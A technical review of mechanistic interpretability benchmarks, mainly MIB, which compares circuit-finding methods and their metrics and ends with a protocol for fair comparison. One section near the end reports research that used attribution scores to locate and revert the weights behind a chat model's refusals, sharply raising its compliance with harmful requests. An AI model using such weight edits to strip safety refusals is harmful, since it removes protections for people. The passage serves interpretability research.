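The published tables show five of the eight submitted methods, and 34 of the 55 cells for each measure are empty. Only Nikankin and colleagues submitted more than three scores. Larger models have the most gaps, and only one of the 15 possible ARC scores is present. Arad and colleagues warn that a gap does not prove that a method is too slow for a model, since a team may have lacked memory or access to processors before the deadline. They did not measure running times. The ensemble needs three sets of gradient scores and a round of mask training, so its gain of 0.03 over the input form on MCQA takes far more computation. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is the clear winner and that which one looks best depends on the metric.

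### Locating variables within a vector

The second track tests how well methods find where in a hidden vector a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Each method uses a featuriser, which rewrites the vector in new coordinates, and identifies the coordinates that hold the quantity. The test replaces those coordinates with their values from another prompt and measures how often the model's answer changes as it should. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its coordinates from examples of how the answer should change, generally does best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned without supervision, were no better than single neurons, except for the continent of a city in Gemma 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average success rate for the position of the right answer in MCQA was 77% with DAS, 66%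 with neurons and 58% with autoencoder features. In the competition, one team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the rate for the country of a city in Llama from 58% to 70%, though the version they tested on carrying did not improve on DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible featuriser can find a variable that the model does not use, so a higher score may reflect what the featuriser has learned rather than what the model computes.

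### The leaderboard and the 2026 workshop

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, so it can include later methods. The history of its code, which mib-bench hosts on Hugging Face, includes a fix for ARC submissions, so technical problems may also have contributed to the empty ARC cells.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announces a special track for studies that repeat established interpretability results and add controls, effect sizes, and new models or datasets. The workshop's 2026 programme does not include the benchmark competition. One reason the organisers give for the track is that some popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. MIB's random baseline does not test for this, because it shuffles the components of a trained model rather than applying an attribution method to an untrained one.

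In the call for its Reproducibility Challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) suggests strengthening a paper's baselines, removing parts of a method to see which matter, and trying other models, tasks or metrics. The competition entries would be good candidates for this, because the tables by Arad and colleagues report results for Nikankin and colleagues' three changes to edge selection only in combination, and give no scores for the ensemble on Gemma 2 or Llama. Submissions closed at the end of July, and the workshop takes place in Budapest in late October 2026.

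## Judging a ranking that rests on one benchmark

A method's place on a leaderboard depends on the circuits it finds and on how the benchmark scores them. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their edge-level entry for Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) ranked first on the official MIB leaderboard, with an average CPR (the area under the faithfulness curve) of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On individual model-task pairs, MAttr's score was between 45.9% and 343.0% higher. In October, the group behind the rival method JuntaLearner argued that most of MAttr's CPR advantage comes from overshoot, or faithfulness above 1.

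### What a CPR of 5.6 means

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, and its weight in the CPR sum is 0.25. The smaller circuits must therefore have a weighted average faithfulness of (5.6 − 0.25)/0.749 = 7.1. In the invented example used earlier, the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and −3.4 when everything is ablated. A circuit with a faithfulness of 7.1 would have a logit difference of −3.4 + 7.1 × 6.9 = 45.6. The full model makes Mary about 33 times as probable as John, and this circuit would make her more than 10¹⁹ times as probable.

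If every circuit matched the model exactly, CPR would be 0.999, so at least 4.6 of MAttr's 5.6 points are overshoot. Most of its lead over the runner-up is also overshoot, provided the runner-up's faithfulness never fell below zero. In that case, the runner-up's area below 1 is at least 0.25, so MAttr can lead by at most 0.75 there. At least 2.9 points of the 3.65-point lead, or 79%, therefore come from faithfulness above 1.

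These circuits must also have an average CMD, the area between the curve and 1, of at least 4.6. Random rankings average 0.72 on the benchmark, so by this measure the circuits imitate the model less well than randomly ordered ones do. This results from training to maximise the logit difference, since MAttr's CPR stays close to 1 when it trains on KL divergence instead.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards overshoot and large circuits, and that even a random order scores about 0.25. They use it because it is the benchmark's main measure, and they report compactness alongside it.

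### The same rankings scored by compactness

Compactness, which averages a circuit's accuracy over sizes on a logarithmic scale, gives no credit for overshoot. The table shows edge rankings on the benchmark's validation prompts, averaged over 12 pairs of model and task. (Arora and colleagues count addition and subtraction separately, which gives 12 pairs instead of 11.)

| Edge ranking | CPR | Compactness |
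|---|---|---|
| MAttr, default settings | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| MAttr with plain gradient descent | 6.36 | 0.93 |
| MAttr with plain gradient descent and more small budgets | 5.89 | 0.94 |
| EAP-IG, input form | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Expected gradients | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Edge Pruning, one target size | 2.53 | 0.56 |

The default version of MAttr has by far the highest CPR but scores worse than EAP-IG on compactness. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent closes most of that gap and lowers CPR by only 0.23. A researcher can therefore get a high CPR from MAttr without giving up much accuracy in small circuits.

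However, even the best version in the table has no clear advantage on compactness. Expected gradients, which takes the gradient at one random point between each pair of prompts, does equally well and needs no training. The choice between these methods should depend on how much compute each needs, or on whether the researcher wants components that push the answer as far as possible.

### A reanalysis by a competitor

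In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored MAttr's released circuits and circuits from a single untuned run of JuntaLearner on the benchmark's public test prompts. Summed over the 12 pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were 0.24 and 0.92 respectively. When they split each method's CPR into the areas below and above 1, most of MAttr's lead was in the area above 1.

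This comparison used circuits of whole nodes, but the leaderboard entry that scored 5.6 used edges. The reanalysis therefore doesn't test that entry directly, although the arithmetic above leads to the same conclusion about it.

The published node scores are not quite consistent either. The CPR values that Arora and colleagues report for MAttr's node circuits add up to 24.7, which would make the total of 1 − CMD at most −0.7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a total of 1.0, so the two groups probably differed in which circuits they scored, how they counted sizes or how they handled negative values. Either total would be a poor result for MAttr on CMD.

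Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report that MAttr's average faithfulness curve rises earlier than JuntaLearner's, which gives MAttr the higher circuit recognition score (CRS) for faithfulness. CRS caps every value at 1, so overshoot cannot explain that lead. MAttr's node circuits therefore recover the behaviour well with few components, though larger circuits exceed it by a wide margin.

JuntaLearner's CMD is also far from the best on the benchmark. It averages 0.24 with nodes, while the input form of EAP-IG averages 0.07 with edges. The difference may come mostly from using nodes, which generally do worse than edges on CMD. Even so, beating MAttr on CMD is not enough reason to choose JuntaLearner for that measure.

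### New metrics from the makers of a new method

Vaidyanathan and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, because they propose both JuntaLearner and three of the measures used to judge it: CRS; kill, the damage done by ablating the circuit; and net, which subtracts the damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner beat MAttr on kill and net over the 12 benchmark pairs, however they summarised the curves.

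The main experiments cover five tasks in three models and use only attention heads. The table gives each measure's average CRS over the 15 combinations of task and model.

| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact removal effects, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact removal effects, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
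| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The tuned row is the least reliable. For each combination and each measure, Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the configuration with the highest CRS on that same measure from 24 to 76 candidates. If 24 equally good configurations had measured scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.04 too high on average. The tuned row is ahead of the default row by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, so some or all of that gain could be due to chance. Averaging over random seeds reduces this problem for configurations they ran more than once. They state the selection rule and describe the tuned scores as what tuning can achieve within a limited search.

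The default row is a fairer guide, although each default was also chosen by its median score on these tasks. It is almost identical to the row for exact removal effects ranked by signed value. JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage over exact patching is therefore its speed on large models.

Ranking by signed instead of absolute value raises exact patching's kill from 0.56 to 0.64 and EAP's from 0.39 to 0.56. EAP's gain is larger than the gap between JuntaLearner's default and MAttr. A new method could seem to beat EAP by a wide margin only because the experimenter ranked EAP's scores by absolute value.

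### Training on the measure used for scoring

MAttr and JuntaLearner each do best on a test that resembles their training. MAttr trains by ablating everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit itself, as the kill test does. MAttr beat the JuntaLearner default on faithfulness in eight of the 15 combinations, but the default beat MAttr on kill in 12 and on net in 13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say the difference in training is the likely reason.

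Training a method on the benchmark's own measure is fine if that measure is exactly what the user wants. Someone who needs to disable a behaviour, for example, has good reason to train for its removal. It becomes a problem when the measure stands in for some broader quality, because training also raises the score in ways that don't improve that quality, as MAttr's overshoot shows.

Uniform gradient sampling, another way of learning masks, shows how misleading the resulting gap can be. Arora and colleagues list these validation scores for edges:

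| Task and model | CPR, MAttr | CPR, uniform gradient sampling | Compactness, MAttr | Compactness, uniform gradient sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 10.59 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5 | 4.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| MCQA, Qwen2.5 | 7.24 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Uniform gradient sampling falls far behind on CPR, but its scores are close to the 0.999 that a perfect imitation would get. On two of the three pairs, its circuits also rank the right answer first more often than MAttr's do. A CPR near 1 can also result from overshoot at some circuit sizes and failure at others, so these scores don't prove that its circuits imitate the model well. Still, a good imitation would get similar scores, and a leaderboard sorted by CPR would place it near the bottom.

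The same reversal occurs among nodes. Differentiable binary masking, which Arora and colleagues trained for a single size, has a higher average CPR than integrated gradients with ten steps (1.48 against 1.30) but much lower compactness (0.31 against 0.47).

Gradient methods seem to benefit less from a target that matches the scoring measure. They estimate effects on a chosen output but do not adjust the circuit to increase it. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) scored circuits by KL divergence and ran EAP-IG with either the logit difference or KL divergence as its target. Switching to KL divergence helped on one of ten behaviours, made no difference to circuit size on most and required more edges on others. For IOI, the number of edges needed rose from 1,000 to 1,500.

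### Using the same intervention to search and to test

A method also has an advantage when its search uses the same intervention as the test. This may partly explain why EAP does better on MIB with counterfactual values than with mean values.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues pinned the witnesses during training but not in the kill test, which raises the same issue. A ranking trained with witnesses is therefore tested under different conditions from those it was trained in, and its lower kill in these experiments is not evidence that it describes the heads' roles less accurately. Despite this mismatch, configurations with witnesses had the highest net on all five tasks on Qwen3-1.7B.

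The choice of candidate components can also hide differences between methods. Arora and colleagues compared node rankings and found that MAttr disagreed with the weaker gradient methods about MLP blocks, but not about attention heads. Kill and net leave out MLP blocks, the components on which some of the methods differ most.

An experimenter can check the ranking by testing each circuit under a second ablation that no method used in its search. If the same method leads under both ablations, its lead is unlikely to come from using the same ablation in its search as in the benchmark. If the order changes, the experimenter should report both results and name the ablation used for each.

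### Baselines with less tuning

Developers usually give a new method more attention than the older methods they compare it with. Arora and colleagues took some care to avoid this by rerunning several baselines instead of copying the benchmark's scores. Their results show how much a single setting can matter. On nodes, integrated gradients had an average CPR of 0.82 with the benchmark's five steps and 1.30 with ten, and using 30 steps brought no further gain.

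Much of the improvement came from a few pairs of task and model. On IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score rose from 0.25 to 1.37, where 0.25 is what a useless ranking would get. A reader who saw only the five-step result might conclude that integrated gradients cannot find this circuit. On the public test prompts, the extra steps reduced MAttr's average lead over integrated gradients from 1.24 to 0.77. For edges, doubling the steps raised CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61, so a number of steps that is adequate for one kind of component may be a poor choice for another.

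The mask-learning baselines had a different disadvantage, because each training run optimises a mask for only one of the ten circuit sizes that the benchmark scores. When Arora and colleagues trained separate masks for several sizes, MAttr's average lead at node level fell from 0.59 to 0.21 over differentiable binary masking, and from 0.44 to 0.21 over the node version of Edge Pruning. MAttr kept that lead with far less computation. At edge level, MAttr leads Edge Pruning by 3.95, but the comparison includes only a single-size version of Edge Pruning, so some of that lead probably comes from the same disadvantage.

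In their experiments on 15 combinations, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tuned JuntaLearner more than the MAttr baseline. They ran MAttr with its published settings, but chose JuntaLearner's settings through a large search on the same combinations. The MIB comparison is more even because JuntaLearner had a single run for each pair. JuntaLearner's training objective did come from pilot runs on one of the benchmark's tasks, but those runs used validation prompts.

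The choice of random seed can also inflate a trained method's score. Arora and colleagues report a main node result of 2.99 for ARC challenge in Llama-3.1-8B, but the average over three seeds is 2.50. The overall average changes little (2.06 against 2.03), but the gap on ARC challenge would matter to anyone choosing a method for that task.

### Missing results

Uniform gradient sampling has results for only three of the 12 pairs. MAttr wins on all three, but with so few pairs the signed-rank test that Arora and colleagues use cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, and they correctly list none for this comparison.

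Gaps can also change the order of two methods. Edge Pruning has a higher average CPR than the input form of EAP-IG, at 2.53 against 1.56. It wins on all nine pairs that use GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 or Llama, and loses on all three that use Gemma 2:

| Pairs included | Edge Pruning | EAP-IG, input form |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 2.53 | 1.56 |
| Three in Gemma 2 | 1.03 | 2.11 |
| Nine in the other models | 3.03 | 1.38 |

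If one team had submitted only Gemma results and another only Llama results, the difference between their averages would reflect the models more than the methods. A fair comparison of two methods therefore uses only the model-task pairs on which both have scores, and its result holds only for those pairs.

Even a full table of results is limited evidence for a ranking. MAttr beat every edge baseline that has a complete set of results on all 12 pairs, which gives p < 0.001 for each comparison. But six of the pairs use Llama-3.1-8B, and some of the tasks are closely related, such as addition and subtraction, so the 12 wins are weaker evidence about a new model than 12 wins on unrelated models would be. The small p-values show that MAttr's higher CPR is unlikely to be chance, but not that CPR measures the right thing.

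### Built networks and ordinary models

Methods can rank differently on a network built with a known circuit than on ordinary models. On MIB, EAP with mean ablation does slightly better than the input form of EAP-IG on the small built network but much worse on ordinary models. Exact patching comes last on the built network, despite its high CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small.

These reversals are hard to interpret because the built network differs from ordinary models and is also scored differently, by counting correct edges instead of measuring behaviour. Measuring faithfulness on the built network as well would separate the two effects. If EAP with means found more of the correct edges but produced less faithful circuits, the choice of score would explain the reversal. If its circuits were also more faithful, the cause would more likely be the network itself.

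### When the smallest circuit wins

A benchmark can also set the faithfulness a circuit must reach and compare how many edges each method needs to reach it. Khadka did this for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. The comparison includes ACDC, EAP-IG with greedy selection, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to remove edges step by step from the 3,000 that EAP-IG scores highest. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence from the full model to the divergence when every edge is cut. It cannot exceed 1, so overshooting the full model's behaviour counts as an error.

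The table shows how many edges each method used to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. For EAP-IG, it shows the result for the better of the two targets.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | not reached |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
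| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not reached | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country–capital | not reached | 3,000 | not reached |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

Khadka states that ACDC returns the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten behaviours. This is true against the learned policy, but EAP-IG needs slightly fewer edges for acronyms, so ACDC has the smallest circuit overall on eight. The three closest results are uncertain. Every EAP-IG circuit has a round number of edges, so Khadka probably tried only certain sizes, and EAP-IG might have reached the target with fewer than 100 edges.

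The policy's circuit is also more faithful on Greater-Than (0.98, compared with 0.94 for ACDC's), so its closer match may account for part of the difference in size. But this is unlikely to explain why it is more than five times as large.

ACDC is again well matched to the test, since its search also uses KL divergence. There were also three ACDC thresholds to choose from for each behaviour. Its disadvantage is that it took between about 3,400 and 19,900 forward passes per behaviour, compared with about 2,500 for the policy. EAP-IG needs no further passes once its scores are computed.

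The policy's low pass count excludes its training, which took about 600,000 passes. On average, the policy uses about 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC, so it would have to find circuits for more than 100 behaviours to make up for the training. For the seven behaviours outside its training set, the circuits in the table also needed about 40,000 passes of extra training each, more than ACDC used. Khadka therefore claims no saving in total computation, and the contribution is a search procedure that transfers to new behaviours.

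### Whether a high rank predicts usefulness

People often want to locate a behaviour so that they can change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. They used causal tracing, which restores a model's internal states to find where it stores a fact, and then edited the fact at different layers. The tracing results did not help identify the best layer for replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the editing problem, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

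The tracing results could still be right. An edit can work anywhere that lets it change the output, even if the model stores the original fact elsewhere. Suppose component A supplies a fact, and B carries it to the output. Restoring A's activation may bring the fact back, but an edit to B can replace the fact without changing A.

Chang, Thomason and Jia later found a related problem when they studied memorised text. Removing the neurons selected for one passage often affected other passages too. A component with a high importance score may therefore do more than one job.

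Arora and colleagues report a more encouraging result from using MAttr to find which weight changes make a chat model refuse harmful requests. They blended the chat model's weights with those of its base model, and trained the scores with a reward for answering instead of refusing. They then restored the top-scoring 1% of weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their base values. For comparison, they did the same with scores from expected gradients, using the same loss.

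| Model | Compliance with harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| 1% restored, MAttr | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| 1% restored, expected gradients | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |

Both edits removed most refusals, but only the one based on MAttr largely preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. The results were similar on a second set of harmful requests that Arora and colleagues did not use in training. The ranking was therefore useful for making a specific change to the model, and the better ranking led to a better edit.

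This is limited evidence that a method's place on the MIB leaderboard predicts its success at editing. MAttr has the higher CPR, but comparing two methods on one behaviour cannot establish a correlation. Arora and colleagues also trained new scores for the edit itself, so the experiment mainly supports training a ranking for its intended use. Hase and colleagues instead tested whether scores from one kind of experiment would carry over to another.

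To test whether benchmark rank is useful in general, researchers could rank ten or more methods on the benchmark and use each one's top components for the same edits. They would then measure how well the benchmark order predicts the methods' order by editing success and, as a second outcome, by damage to other behaviours. Kill and net may predict these outcomes better than CPR because they measure what happens when the selected components change, but that also needs testing.

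### A protocol for comparing methods

The following steps are for a researcher who wants to choose between attribution methods, or to show that a new one is better.

1. Write down what the circuit is for and choose the main measure before running anything. Use CMD for circuits that should imitate the model, CRS or compactness for small circuits, and kill with net for removing a behaviour. CPR suits a search for components that promote an answer, when overshoot is welcome.
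2. Fix the prompts, counterfactuals, candidate components, ablation and circuit sizes for all methods. Count sizes in the same way throughout, and give the formula or code version for each method.
3. Include a random order and plain EAP as baselines, and exact patching if the model is small enough. Rank each baseline by signed and by absolute value, and use validation prompts to choose between them.
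4. Give every method the same budget for tuning, counted in forward and backward passes. For example, allow 20 configurations each, or let faster methods try more until they have used the same computation. If a mask method trains for one size at a time, either train it at several sizes or compare methods only at that size.
5. Choose each configuration on validation prompts, then run it once on test prompts that played no part in the choice. Report the number of configurations tried. If the settings differ between tasks, report a second result with one setting for all tasks.
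6. Train mask methods on at least two losses, such as the logit difference and KL divergence. A method that leads only when its loss matches the measure may still be the right choice for that measure, but the report should not call it better in general.
7. Plot faithfulness at every size and divide CPR into the area below 1 and the area above it. Calculate CPR and CMD from the same circuits. If a method uses different circuits for the two measures, say so and give both scores for each set.
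8. Compare two methods only on the pairs of model and task that both completed, and show each pair's result as well as the average. For each gap, state whether the method failed, ran out of memory or was never tried. Average within each model first if one model has most of the tasks.
9. Repeat trained methods with at least five seeds, and resample the test prompts to estimate the uncertainty in each difference between methods. Decide the number of seeds in advance. Adding seeds only where a result is unclear makes the final intervals harder to trust, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge about their own.
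10. Repeat the evaluation with a second ablation and, if possible, on networks with a known circuit. For each method, report the total number of passes, including tuning and training.
11. Try the leading two or three methods on the intended use. For an edit, change the same number of components with each method, then measure the target behaviour and several others that should stay the same. Include a random choice of components and a simple rule, such as always editing the same layer, because an attribution method is worth its cost only if it does better than these.
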